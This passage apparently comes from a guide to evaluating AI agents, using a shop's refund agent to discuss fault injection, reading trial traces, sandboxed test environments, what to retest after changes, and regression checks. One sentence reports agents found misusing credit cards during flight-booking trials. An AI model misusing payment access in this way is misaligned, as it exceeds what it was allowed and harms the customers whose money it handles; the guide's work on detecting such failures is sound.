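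Injecting errors into a system can reveal failures that spread between its parts. Pan and colleagues cite a simulation in which researchers injected errors into the modules that a driverless car uses to detect objects and estimate its own position. Models that treated the modules' errors as independent fitted the results worse than a model in which an error in one module could trigger errors in others, an effect that testing each module alone would have missed.

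A trial's traces often contain failures that the score leaves out. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used a language model to help read its records and found agents misusing credit cards in flight-booking tasks. A refund trial also needs strict limits on what the agent can reach, and Pan and colleagues recommend closed test environments with no network access by default. Even with good copies, a trial lasts only days or weeks, and its invented customers may be more patient and honest than real ones.

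### What to retest after a change

Test results may no longer hold after the model, its instructions, a tool or the data changes. Rerunning every test after each small edit would be expensive, but developers can choose tests based on what the change could affect.

| Change | What the shop should retest |
|---|---|
| New model | Everything, since any behaviour may have changed |
| New instructions | Ordinary requests of every kind, rewordings, and requests the agent should refuse |
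| New tool or data format | Every task that uses the tool, with format changes and injected faults |
| New refund rules | Requests whose right answer changed, after correcting the answer key, and a sample of the others |
| New customers or a busier season | New kinds of request, and the shares used to convert stress results |

A control outside the agent may not need retesting when the model changes. If the payment software caps refunds at the order price, a new model doesn't weaken the cap, but a new version of the payment software might.

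Comparing total scores can miss new failures. Suppose the old and new versions each fail 20 of the same 1,000 requests, but only five requests fail in both. The failure rate is unchanged, but the new version fails 15 requests that the old one handled correctly. The shop should rerun those 15 several times to see which fail consistently and which failed by chance. It should also add every past failure to its tests so that it notices if a later change brings one back.

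A fixed set of tests becomes less useful as developers adjust the agent to pass it. Rabanser and colleagues recommend tests that a program can regenerate with changed details, such as new names, dates and field formats. They also recommend rerunning tests regularly. The shop's bank or model provider can change something without notice, and a weekly run of the same few hundred refund requests might reveal the change before customers complain.
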